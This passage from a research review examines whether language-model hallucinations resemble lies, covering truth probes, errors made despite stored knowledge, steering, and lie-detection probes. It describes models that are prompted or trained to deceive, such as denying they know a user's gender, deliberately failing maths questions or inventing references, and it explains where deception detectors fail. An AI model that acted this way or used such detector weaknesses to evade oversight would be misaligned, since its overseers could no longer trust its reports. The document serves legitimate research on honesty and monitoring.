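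Even this limited result concerns statements that researchers gave to a model. Marks and Tegmark explicitly exclude the correctness of answers to questions from what they mean by truth, and Poulis and colleagues treat the truth of statements and the correctness of answers as different subjects. The data used to train probes also differ. Marks and Tegmark wrote one true and one false statement about each city, so a model's familiarity with a city doesn't help predict whether a statement about it is true. Cheang and colleagues found that familiarity does help predict which of a model's answers to questions are right. Probes trained on the two kinds of data could therefore find different directions even if the model had only one representation of truth.

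The evidence for a shared signal is weaker for answers that models write themselves. Azizian and colleagues found nearly perpendicular truth directions for different tasks, and Orgad and colleagues' probes did little better than output probabilities on unfamiliar tasks. Bürger and colleagues' classifier worked on model-written text, but their prompts led the model to lie, often about things it could answer correctly. A classifier can compare such a lie with information stored in the model, but when a model invents a birthday, it may have no stored date for comparison.

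Ravfogel and colleagues' mechanism suggests another reason the two signals would differ. Their toy model detects falsehood when the text differs from what it has memorized. If a model has memorized a wrong answer and writes it, the text matches its memory, and the answer should register as true. If it has memorized the right answer but writes another one, because of a common phrase or an unlucky random choice, the mismatch should be detectable. A truth direction learned from statements might therefore detect the second kind of error but miss the first. Its value for explaining hallucinations would then depend on how often models answer incorrectly despite having memorized the right answer.

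## How many false answers are given despite knowledge

Estimates of the share of models' errors made despite knowing the right answer range from about 4% to more than 70%. The range is wide partly because researchers define knowledge differently and divide by different totals. The most relevant cases for judging whether a model is dishonest are those where it confidently states a falsehood while its hidden states indicate the truth with equal confidence.

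### When probe and query disagree

Liu and colleagues, who gave the example of Sting, looked for such cases directly. They queried two models, trained a linear probe on each model's last hidden state, and sorted the disagreements into three classes:

- Confabulation: the query gives a confident wrong answer and the probe is unsure.
- Heterogeneity: the probe and the query do well on different questions, so that one is often unsure where the other is right.
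- "Deception": the query is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right.

Accuracy alone cannot separate these classes. If a model gives 95% probability to a wrong answer, a probe counts as correct whether it gives the right answer 55%, which is barely better than a coin toss, or 95%. Only the 95% result suggests that the model represents the truth clearly. Liu and colleagues took the word "deception" from earlier research and do not claim that the models had any intent. They consider this kind of disagreement between model and probe necessary, but not sufficient, for a model to believe one thing and say another.

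The models were GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. BoolQ contains yes-no questions from web searches, SciQ contains science exam questions (here with one right and one wrong option), and CREAK contains true and false claims written by crowd workers.

| Dataset | GPT2-XL: query | GPT2-XL: probe | GPT-J: query | GPT-J: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
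| SciQ | 76.1% | 78.8% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CREAK | 51.1% | 63.5% | 50.4% | 71.0% |

In most disagreements, either the probe or the query was uncertain. On BoolQ and SciQ, confident contradictions were rare, and when the two disagreed, the query was right nearly as often as the probe. Only CREAK produced many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many errors there.

CREAK is also the dataset on which querying did no better than guessing. If a model's confident "true" or "false" is unrelated to the claim, the answer will contradict a confident and correct probe about half the time. Many of the "deception" cases may therefore come from a prompt that didn't work. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt template and thought a better one would probably change the results, especially on CREAK.

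When the researchers gave GPT2-XL labelled examples too, by fine-tuning it on correct question-answer pairs, querying beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe still led by 1.7 points on BoolQ. A weighted average of the query's and the probe's probabilities raised GPT-J's accuracy on SciQ to 90.5%, higher than either method alone, so the query contained some information that the probe missed.

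Both models are tiny by current standards and date from 2019 and 2021, before developers routinely trained models as assistants. The classes are still useful, but we can infer little from the proportions about the chatbots people use now.

### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

Another way to show that a model knows something is to ask it with a different prompt. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig et al., 2024) introduced a method for this, and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman et al., 2025) developed it further. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

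The researchers first showed each model three solved examples followed by a question, and collected six answers: the model's most probable one and five random samples at a low temperature. If all six matched the reference answer exactly, they counted the question as known. If none did, they counted it as unknown. They left out the 3% to 5% of questions in between. For each model, about two thirds of the questions in TriviaQA and about a third of those in Natural Questions counted as known.

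They then asked the known questions again, with a new introduction and only one solved example. A wrong answer at this stage is an error despite knowledge. The introductions were of four kinds:

- an instruction to be accurate, such as "Provide responses that are completely accurate and fact-based";
- a request in the voice of a particular person, such as someone hesitant and apologetic;
- a story, with a few typing errors, about a weak student called Bob who needs only half marks to pass a test;
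- realistic requests for help and ordinary instructions to an assistant, which human raters judged to be neutral.

In the first test, Llama correctly named the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland. After an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", it answered "Arctic fox".

The table shows the share of known questions that the models answered wrongly, as a range across the three models. The last row comes from the 2024 study, which also tried putting wrong answers to other questions in the prompt.

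| Introduction | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic request | 3.7–5.2% | 7.1–10.6% |
| Instruction to be accurate | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Persona | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Story about Bob | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Wrong answers in the prompt | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

The model made only slightly more errors when given Bob's story, which offers an excuse to do badly, than when instructed to be accurate. Most of these errors therefore look more like unstable recall, which almost any change to the prompt can disrupt, than a response to an incentive.

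These percentages are shares of the questions a model knew. We can also use the published counts to estimate roughly what share of its wrong answers were errors despite knowledge. With realistic requests, Llama got 5.2% of its 15,829 known TriviaQA questions wrong, or about 825. If it also missed all 7,356 unknown questions, errors despite knowledge made up about 10% of its wrong answers. The same calculation gives 8% to 10% for the three models on TriviaQA and 4% to 5% on Natural Questions, where they knew less.

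The test for knowledge misses facts that a model has stored but rarely produces, such as the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues reported. Six right answers also don't prove that a model recalls a fact reliably, since a model with a 90% chance of being right each time would pass about half the time. The researchers checked 40 supposed errors by hand and found only one that was essentially correct, so grading mistakes probably explain few of the errors. A bigger limitation, which they acknowledge, is that they searched for prompts that cause errors, and hallucinations in everyday use may have other causes.

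When two models both knew the answers, their errors overlapped by only 9% to 16%. Ashuach and colleagues had found that models mostly fail on the same questions, so errors despite knowledge appear to be an exception, and question difficulty explains them poorly.

### How certain the wrong answers are

Simhi and colleagues divide hallucinations into four classes, based on whether the model has the knowledge to answer correctly and how certain it is of its wrong answer.

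| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the right answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Does not know it | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Certainty here refers to the model's probabilities, not its wording, so a model in the "informed hedging" class may write without hedging. The top left class is the closest match to what Liu and colleagues called "deception", except that the evidence of knowledge comes from another prompt instead of a probe.

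The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy, which is higher when a model's sampled answers differ more in meaning. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong answers given despite knowledge, using equal numbers of each.

Depending on the model, dataset and measure, 9% to 43% of errors despite knowledge were made with certainty. These certain errors would be a much smaller share of all hallucinations. For the base version of Mistral, combining these results with the calculation above suggests that they were only about 1% to 2% of all wrong answers.

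"Certain" also overstates the model's confidence in some of these cases. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of this analysis, used a cut-off for base Mistral in one setting of 0.5 first-token probability, and about 20% of the errors despite knowledge exceeded it. For the instruction-tuned Mistral, about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or more. Very confident errors on known questions therefore occur, and post-training seems to make them more common, which fits the loss of calibration that Kadavath and colleagues observed. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was at least as certain of its errors as the 9-billion version.

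Models repeatedly give confident wrong answers to some questions they can answer correctly, so these errors are not just noise. On Natural Questions, the sets of high-certainty errors under two different prompts overlapped by 13% to 41% on average, compared with 4% to 14% for random selections of the same number of errors.

None of this shows that the model represented the truth when it made the mistake. A model that answers correctly under one prompt has stored the fact, but it may fail to retrieve it under another. *HACK* provides some indirect evidence by comparing error detectors. Detectors based on the model's certainty did much worse on errors the model made with certainty than on errors in general, as expected, while a linear probe did almost as well on the former as on the latter. The model's hidden states therefore held some sign of error that did not show in its outputs, but they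 may not have represented the right answer.

### Steering as a test of knowledge

Changing a model's hidden states might bring out a right answer it has stored, but should not help with a fact it never learned. Simhi and colleagues used this reasoning to check their classification. Their technique, steering, follows *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023).

Li and colleagues worked with attention heads, the separate components in each layer that bring in information from other positions. They ran LLaMA-7B on true and false answers from TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite misconceptions, and trained a linear probe on the output of every head. Most heads held little information about truth, but the best one allowed 83% accuracy. The researchers selected the 48 best heads and, each time the model produced a token, changed their outputs as follows:

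new output = old output + α · σ · θ

The direction θ is the difference between a head's mean outputs for true and false answers. σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ, and α sets the strength of the shift. The main experiments used an α of 15, which pushes each selected head's outputs far outside their normal range.

The main measure was the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model could not score well by always replying "I have no comment". Steering raised the score from 30.5% to 43.5% for LLaMA-7B and from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a version trained to follow instructions. Steering in a random direction had almost no effect. Putting solved examples in LLaMA's prompt worked better than steering, with a score of 49.5%, and adding steering to the examples raised that by only about two points.

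Steering also made LLaMA worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its loss from 2.16 to 2.48, and stronger steering made it decline to answer more questions. For Vicuna, another instruction-tuned model, the share of truthful answers rose from 56% to 89%, but the published scores imply that the share of informative ones fell from about 93% to 84%. The method helped most with the kind of misconception it was trained on. On multiple-choice versions of other tests, the directions from TruthfulQA raised LLaMA's accuracy by 1.5 points on TriviaQA and by a little under 5 on both Natural Questions and the MMLU exam questions.

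Li and colleagues cited a gap of 40 percentage points between the probe's accuracy and the model's as motivation for the method. That comparison exaggerates how much of the model's knowledge is missing from its answers, because the probe only had to classify a given answer as true or false, while the model had to produce a true one. Random guessing would be right half the time on the probe's task.

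Simhi and colleagues computed one steering vector from errors that models made despite knowing the answer and another from errors on questions whose answers the models didn't know. They tested each vector on new errors of the same kind. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of errors despite knowledge and 5% to 7% of the others. In the 2024 study, adding an instruction to be "entirely factual and precise" corrected 9% to 51% of errors despite knowledge and only 1% to 3% of the others.

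The difference supports the classification, but it partly reflects how the groups were selected. The researchers chose the first group because another prompt produces the right answer, so that answer was probably already among the model's most likely ones, and any small disturbance might be enough to bring it out. Steering these errors with a random vector, the control that Li and colleagues used on TruthfulQA, would show how much of the effect depends on the direction. Even with the best vector, about four fifths of the errors despite knowledge remained wrong. If the model had clearly represented the right answer and a single truth direction gave access to it, steering should have worked more often.

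### Training a model to act on the signal

Steering changes a model only while it runs. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used internal signals to train one. The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, and they trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. Their system works in four steps:

1. One probe reads the model's hidden states as it writes a long answer and marks each factual claim. Another estimates whether the claim is a hallucination.
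2. If the second probe raises an alarm, the model has to choose whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and write a suitable passage.
3. Two further probes score the retraction or correction. They read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring passages more likely. The reward also depends on whether they are readable and relevant.

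The researchers trained the probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with access to web search. They estimate that 300 steps of training cost about $3,800 with the trained probes and would have cost about $344,000 if Gemini had judged every passage.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 35 came from inserting corrections and retractions into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the model more careful in the text that followed. The remaining 13 came from hallucinations that the corrections and retractions themselves resolved. To reach 58%, the system also had to generate 32 versions of each passage and use the probes to choose among them.

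The untrained model achieved a reduction of about 31% when given the same alarms and inserted passages, so a large part of the benefit came from telling the model where it might be wrong. After training, the model made about as many factual claims per answer (63.4 on average, compared with 63.6 before), so the 10-point improvement did not come from saying less. Its scores on standard benchmarks changed little, though it lost two points on MMLU.

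The system gives some indication of whether the model knew better. It flagged 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Of those, the model replaced 22% with a correct claim, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the rest. Overall, about 12% of hallucinations were corrected and about 20% retracted, even though the training aimed for three corrections to every two retractions. The model could recognise a doubtful claim more often than it could supply the truth, which fits the view that models register uncertainty and guess. These errors arose in the model's ordinary answers, without prompts designed to elicit them.

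However, a detector that responds to obscure names would produce a similar pattern, and the training labels came from outside the model. The researchers also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to measure the final results, so any consistent mistakes it made could have affected both training and testing, although they checked samples by hand.

Another risk of rewarding a model through a probe is that the model may learn to produce text that scores well on the probe without being more accurate. Prasad and colleagues found no sign of this. They attribute that to the frozen copy, whose hidden states training cannot alter, and to the other conditions on the reward. They warn that longer training might change the result.

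### Why other estimates are higher

The figures from Simhi and colleagues are low partly because the researchers require six right answers out of six to count a model as knowing an answer. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, require only one. They varied the wording, the instructions and the sampling settings, and counted the knowledge as accessible if any combination produced the right answer. On TriviaQA and SimpleQA, 62% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B met this condition.

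A test like this is bound to count some lucky guesses. If all combinations count, ten rewordings, three instructions and five sampling settings give a model 150 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of being right, the model would succeed at least once 95% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so the effect will be smaller, but it does not seem negligible. For a typical question in the accessible group, only about 13% to 17% of the rewordings led to a right answer. A model with that success rate has some information about the answer, but probably too little to say that it knows the answer.

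Kim and colleagues also tested the effect of including an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know". Without that instruction, 36% of the wrong answers stayed wrong in every test, with no expression of doubt. With it, the share fell to 4%, because the model expressed uncertainty at least once on most of these questions. This is further evidence that many confident errors are guesses a model would not make if it had another option.

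Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, looked at the model's probabilities when it began a short answer, rather than using a second prompt. They counted an error as made despite available knowledge if tokens that could start the right answer had a combined probability of at least 20%. In nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, 16% to 47% of errors met this condition, and the share rose with model size.

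In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave a combined probability of 0.50 to the possible first tokens of the cathedral's accepted names, including "Saint", "St" and "C". Because this probability was split between several spellings, the most probable single token was "Mos", at 0.31. The model therefore started to write a different answer, even though the right one had more probability overall.

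In about 80% of the cases, however, the model began with a token that fitted the right answer and then went wrong, for example by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that a high probability for "Adam" is little evidence of how strongly the model favoured "Adam Smith". Errors in which the first token was wrong made up only 3% to 10% of the total. Even in these, the largest Qwen model gave the wrong token an average of 1.65 times the combined probability of the right ones, so the wrong answer was usually the one it rated most likely.

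The highest estimate is for the largest models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, judging by how they continued the original passages. But they failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when they answered immediately, and 11% to 12% when they could reason first. GPT-5.2 had stored more than 70% of the facts it appeared not to know.

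A model counted as knowing a fact only if it answered all four questions about that fact correctly more than half the time. Two of the questions reversed the relation, such as asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played. A fact could therefore count as a recall failure even if the model usually answered three of the four questions correctly. Reversed questions were harder than direct ones for almost every model when it had to produce the answer, but no harder when it could choose from a list. This suggests trouble finding the answer more than a tendency to withhold it.

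| Study | What counts as knowing | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simhi and colleagues | Six right answers out of six | Known questions | 4–14% |
| The same, recalculated | Six right answers out of six | All wrong answers | About 4–10% |
| Yeom and colleagues | 20% probability on first tokens of the right answer | All wrong answers | 16–47% |
| The same, strict class | As above, but the model starts with a wrong token | All wrong answers | 3–10% |
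| Kim and colleagues | One right answer under any tested condition | All wrong answers | 62–64% |
| *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* | Completing the fact in its original context | Facts GPT-5.2 did not know | Over 70% |

The choice of questions alone can also make errors despite knowledge look common or rare. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) classified errors on the ScientistQA question set by their apparent cause. The share attributed to missing knowledge fell from 43% to 15% when the researchers kept only questions that had passed an earlier test of the model's knowledge. On TriviaQA, 85% of the errors came from questions that the model also failed without any supporting text.

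Even the high figures are weak evidence of dishonesty. An easier test for knowledge counts more errors as made despite knowledge, but a larger share of them involve facts that the model could produce only with luck, a long hint or time to reason.

### The missing measurement

A representative estimate would start with a current model's wrong answers to questions people actually ask, collected without trying to provoke errors. For each wrong answer, researchers would need to check whether the model answers the same question reliably under other prompts, how confident it was in the wrong answer, and whether a well-calibrated probe trained on other material assigned a high probability to the truth while the model was answering. They could then report the share of wrong answers that met all three conditions.

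None of these studies does this. Liu and colleagues compared the confidence of probes and queries, but on small models with a single prompt. Simhi and colleagues combined knowledge with certainty, but they used prompts chosen to cause errors and mostly tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* covers much larger models, though newer ones have since replaced them. It doesn't measure the models' hidden states or their confidence in wrong answers, and its facts all come from Wikipedia.

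Extrapolating from the small models is hard because the evidence is mixed. As the Gemma 3 models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts they had not stored fell from 85% to 23%, and failures of recall made up more of the remaining errors. Errors on stored facts should therefore be a larger share of all errors in large models. But Villuri and colleagues found that the advantage of probes over output probabilities shrank as models got larger. Large models may often fail to recall stored facts, yet have hidden states that favour the truth no more clearly than their outputs do.

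Testing a leading model's recall with the method from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* costs only about $500. Reading its hidden states is harder for outsiders, but the companies that build the models could do both, and they also have records of users' questions.

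## Whether a hallucination looks like a deliberate lie inside the model

If hallucinations were lies, a probe trained to tell known lies from honest answers should also flag hallucinations. Most work so far has gone into collecting known lies and training such probes, and both have proved harder than expected.

A wrong answer is a deliberate lie only if the model believes the answer is false. Some researchers pick questions that a model answers correctly and instruct it to lie about them. Others train a model to act on a piece of information, such as the user's gender, and to deny having it. In both cases, the evidence for what the model believes comes from its behavior when it isn't lying.

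### A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions

The best-known lie probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). It was trained on true scientific statements from Azaria and Mitchell's collection, each placed once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) uses similar training data. In its example, the model's reply is "The world's largest mammal is the blue whale" both times, but one instruction asks for accurate information and the other for false information.

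The researchers then train a logistic regression probe to predict which instruction preceded the statement, using hidden states from partway through it. To score a new response, they average the probe's output over the response's tokens. They set the cut-off so that only 1% of ordinary chat responses are flagged.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at this rate of false alarms. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce that figure only by repeating an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the cut-off from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all the ordinary responses, instead of first averaging the scores within each response. The two cut-offs can differ because, for example, long responses contribute more tokens to the pool. With the corrected cut-off, the detection rate on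 a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%, which is still far better than chance.

### What the probe may detect instead of lying

The labels in this training data record which instruction the model received, not whether it lied. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often the two agree when both instructions are equally common:

agreement = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

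Here d_honest and d_deceptive are the rates at which the model lies under each instruction. If it lies 2% of the time when told to be honest and 90% of the time when told to deceive, the instruction label matches the lie label in 94% of cases. A probe that detects only the instruction would then look like an excellent lie detector. In a control experiment, the researchers inserted responses that made no claim about the matter, so the model was not lying under either instruction. Probes could still tell the instructions apart.

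von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it suited the character. In one test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so the prompt alone gave away which answers were false. In another, the true and false answers both followed the character's prompt.

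Another test separated truth from obedience by asking the model to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The reply "(13)" is correct but breaks the instruction, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it. The table shows how well some of the probes ranked true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B, measured by AUROC.

| Probe's training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
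|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| The researchers' new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The older probes gave higher honesty scores to false answers that followed the prompt's instructions than to true answers that violated them. The new probe was trained partly on questions where the prompt ordered the model to give the wrong answer, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. Its score on the characters' answers is better evidence that it detects something closer to truth.

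These results make it risky to apply the older probes to hallucinations. A hallucinating model usually does what the user asked by answering the question, often with the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. A probe that detects obedience or probability would therefore rate many hallucinations as honest, whatever the model represents about their truth. The new probe might do better, but von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly, so they did not test it on hallucinations either.

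### What an instruction to deceive changes

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to label statements "True" or "False" after a neutral prompt, a prompt to be truthful, or a prompt to be deceptive and answer incorrectly. The deceptive prompt reduced accuracy on simple statements from 97% to 10% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 98% to 16% for Gemma 2 9B, but only from 96% to 92% for Mistral 7B. Researchers therefore have to check a model's answers rather than assume that it lied when instructed to.

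Long and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to compare the features active in Llama and Gemma under each prompt. The features changed little between the neutral and truthful prompts but shifted much more under the deceptive one. For statements about cities, the shift in Llama was sharpest around layers 10 to 15 of 32. Hallucinations normally occur under neutral or truthful prompts. If this shift marks lying in general, it should also appear when a model gives a wrong answer without being told to deceive. The comparison can't show whether it does, because it averages over whole sets of statements under each prompt.

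Linear probes could also predict the model's answer under all three prompts. Long and colleagues suggest that the model keeps the facts intact and reverses its answer late in its processing. But they trained a separate probe for each prompt. If a model nearly always gives the opposite of the truth, a probe that predicts its answer is a truth probe with the sign reversed, so high accuracy doesn't show that the model represents truth the same way under each prompt. A better test would be to train a probe under the neutral prompt and apply it under the deceptive one. Ying and colleagues did something similar when they tested truth probes on a model pretending to be dishonest, and the probes scored close to chance.

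### Whether the test models believe what they deny

The lies may also be mislabelled. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers lack examples they can confidently call deceptive. Chughtai also co-wrote the 2025 probe paper.

One of Smith and colleagues' examples comes from MASK, a benchmark designed to measure honesty separately from accuracy. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who knows about a possible security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. MASK counts a denial as dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. An author who writes a lie for a character isn't trying to deceive the reader. When Smith and colleagues told the model that it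 could stop role-playing, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again.

A prompt can also change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the prompt changed its belief about its identity. If so, its claim to be Qwen was false but honest, which makes it more like a hallucination than a lie.

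Training a model to lie doesn't guarantee that its lies are deliberate. A model trained to give wrong answers after a certain phrase might know that they are wrong, might have come to believe them, or might have learned to produce them without any belief about them. Smith and colleagues also point out that a detector of known falsehoods should not react to simple mistakes. Researchers don't yet know whether an ordinary hallucination is a mistake or a known falsehood, so they can't assume either when they label their test data.

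MASK compares a model's statements with its beliefs but doesn't measure hidden states, so its scores can't show whether mistakes and known falsehoods look alike inside the model.

### Different lies, different directions

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) gathers several kinds of lie in one benchmark. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, used four of them to test probes on Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters:

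- **Persuasion:** the prompt tells the model to convince the user of something false about itself, for instance that it is human.
- **Secret gender:** the model has learned the user's gender in training and denies knowing it.
- **Harmful choice:** the model gives a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in a harmful context, although it normally answers correctly.
- **Denied knowledge:** the model denies knowing how to do something dangerous, although it has shown that it knows.

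The table compares the AUROC of a linear probe trained on other kinds of lies with that of one trained on the same kind. The researchers read the hidden states at one fifth and two thirds of the model's depth.

| Kind of lie | Trained on other lies: one fifth | Two thirds | Trained on the same kind: one fifth | Two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Secret gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
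| Harmful choice | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Denied knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

A probe trained on one kind of lie could usually separate those lies from honest answers using the model's hidden states, but a probe trained on other kinds often missed them. For denied knowledge, the second probe ranked most lies as more honest than the honest answers. The comparison is slightly unfair because the first probe used hidden states recorded after a follow-up question about deception. Even so, these lies don't seem to share a single internal signal, so a hallucination could resemble one kind of lie and not another.

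Some of the labels are doubtful too, because some of the "lies" may have been correct answers to questions with a faulty answer key. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the harmful-choice questions that Llama 3.3 70B had answered, and it disagreed with the official answer for 34% of the supposed lies, compared with 13% of the honest answers.

### Prompted and trained lies in the same study

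To address these problems, Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested the same detectors on prompted lies and on trained models whose beliefs they had checked.

The prompted lies came from trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The questions were then asked again with one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying, through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. This gave about 5,000 examples, which were run on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

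They compared four detectors:

- Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, retrained for each model;
- a new probe that asks the model "Did you lie?" and reads the hidden state at its yes or no;
- a classifier that asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and uses the probabilities of the replies;
- a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the whole exchange, including any reasoning the model wrote before its answer.

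The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing gives 0.5. On prompted lies, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models (rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71). The first probe's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.64 for a small Qwen model to 0.95 for several larger models.

For the trained lies, the researchers made 13 models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Each had one of seven hidden behaviours, such as deliberately failing maths questions asked in English. For each model, they wrote a prompt describing the behaviour and collected the original model's responses to about 2,000 questions under that prompt. Another model lightly edited the responses, and the researchers trained the original model on them with the prompt removed.

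One of these models had learned that the user was female. When asked to translate a story about a trip to the bakery into French, it used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente", and its written reasoning gave the user's gender as the reason. When asked directly for the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew but should deny knowing, and replied that it had no information. The translation is good evidence that the model believed the user was female, because the request didn't ask about gender.

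To check that such beliefs were more than a habit of answering certain questions, the researchers tested the models on tasks unlike those in training. The gender models based on the older Qwen version acted on the trained gender in 60% of these tasks, and those based on the newer version did so in 78%. Perfect scores weren't necessary, because a model could often give a reasonable answer without using the information. An earlier model from another group, trained to believe that the user was female, still assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

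Detection was much worse for the trained models. The table shows medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted | Trained | AUROC: prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models, but it could read their reasoning, and Cooney and colleagues kept only responses in which that reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. The score doesn't show how well the judge would do if the reasoning left the belief out.

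The AUROC figures are less discouraging than the balanced accuracies. Both probes ranked a lie above an honest answer about three times in four, so part of the failure came from the cut-off, which the researchers had set using ordinary chat responses. This signal is too weak to support a confident statement about what a model believes.

To test whether the training or the type of lie caused the low scores, the researchers gave the original prompts about the user's gender to a Qwen model without this training. The first probe was still at chance, so it fails on this type of lie whether the lie comes from training or from a prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, which suggests that training lowered its score on the trained models.

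If a probe misses lies in models that demonstrably act on the information they deny, a low score from that probe during a hallucination is poor evidence that the model isn't lying.

In one of the seven behaviours, which comes close to hallucination, the model invents academic references when it answers questions about AI safety. Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested a newer probe on a model with this behaviour and got AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.99, depending on whether the previous turn had triggered the behaviour. However, the lie in this test is the model's denial that it invents references, not the invented references themselves. The lies were all about references and the honest denials were about other behaviours, so this difference in subject may have helped the probe tell them apart.

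### Falsehoods that nobody trained for an experiment

Casademunt and colleagues avoided artificial lies by studying Chinese developers' models, which censor politically sensitive topics. When asked how government policy has affected Uyghur traditions, Qwen3-32B usually replies that the government has always protected them, but it occasionally describes restrictions, so it has some of the relevant knowledge.

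The researchers wrote 960 questions on 12 topics, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and Falun Gong, and for their main test kept 90 of those answered least accurately. They compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts drawn from an uncensored model and checked by another.

Training a smaller Qwen3 model on general examples of honesty, none of them about these topics, raised the share of facts it revealed over ten attempts from 26% to 73%. Those examples can't have supplied the facts, so the model must already have stored them. This is stronger evidence of knowledge than the occasional correct answer.

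The researchers then tested whether they could identify the false responses. The simplest method was to show a model its own response, presented as another model's, and ask whether it was accurate. This worked almost as well as asking an uncensored model. A probe trained on pairs like the blue whale example did nearly as well for the smaller model, but somewhat worse for Qwen3-32B. The probe's training data had nothing to do with Chinese politics, so the censored models do seem to represent something about whether their responses are false.

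Of these test cases, the censored answers are probably the closest to lies that occur in ordinary use, but it is less clear whether the probe detects the lying. Casademunt and colleagues chose the probe's instructions partly by how well the probe separated true from false answers in TruthfulQA, so it may respond to false statements in general. A useful control would be to run the probe on the same models' wrong answers about obscure, uncensored subjects. If it reacted only to the censored falsehoods, that would suggest that suppressing a fact differs inside the model from not knowing it.

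### Lies and hallucinations in the same model

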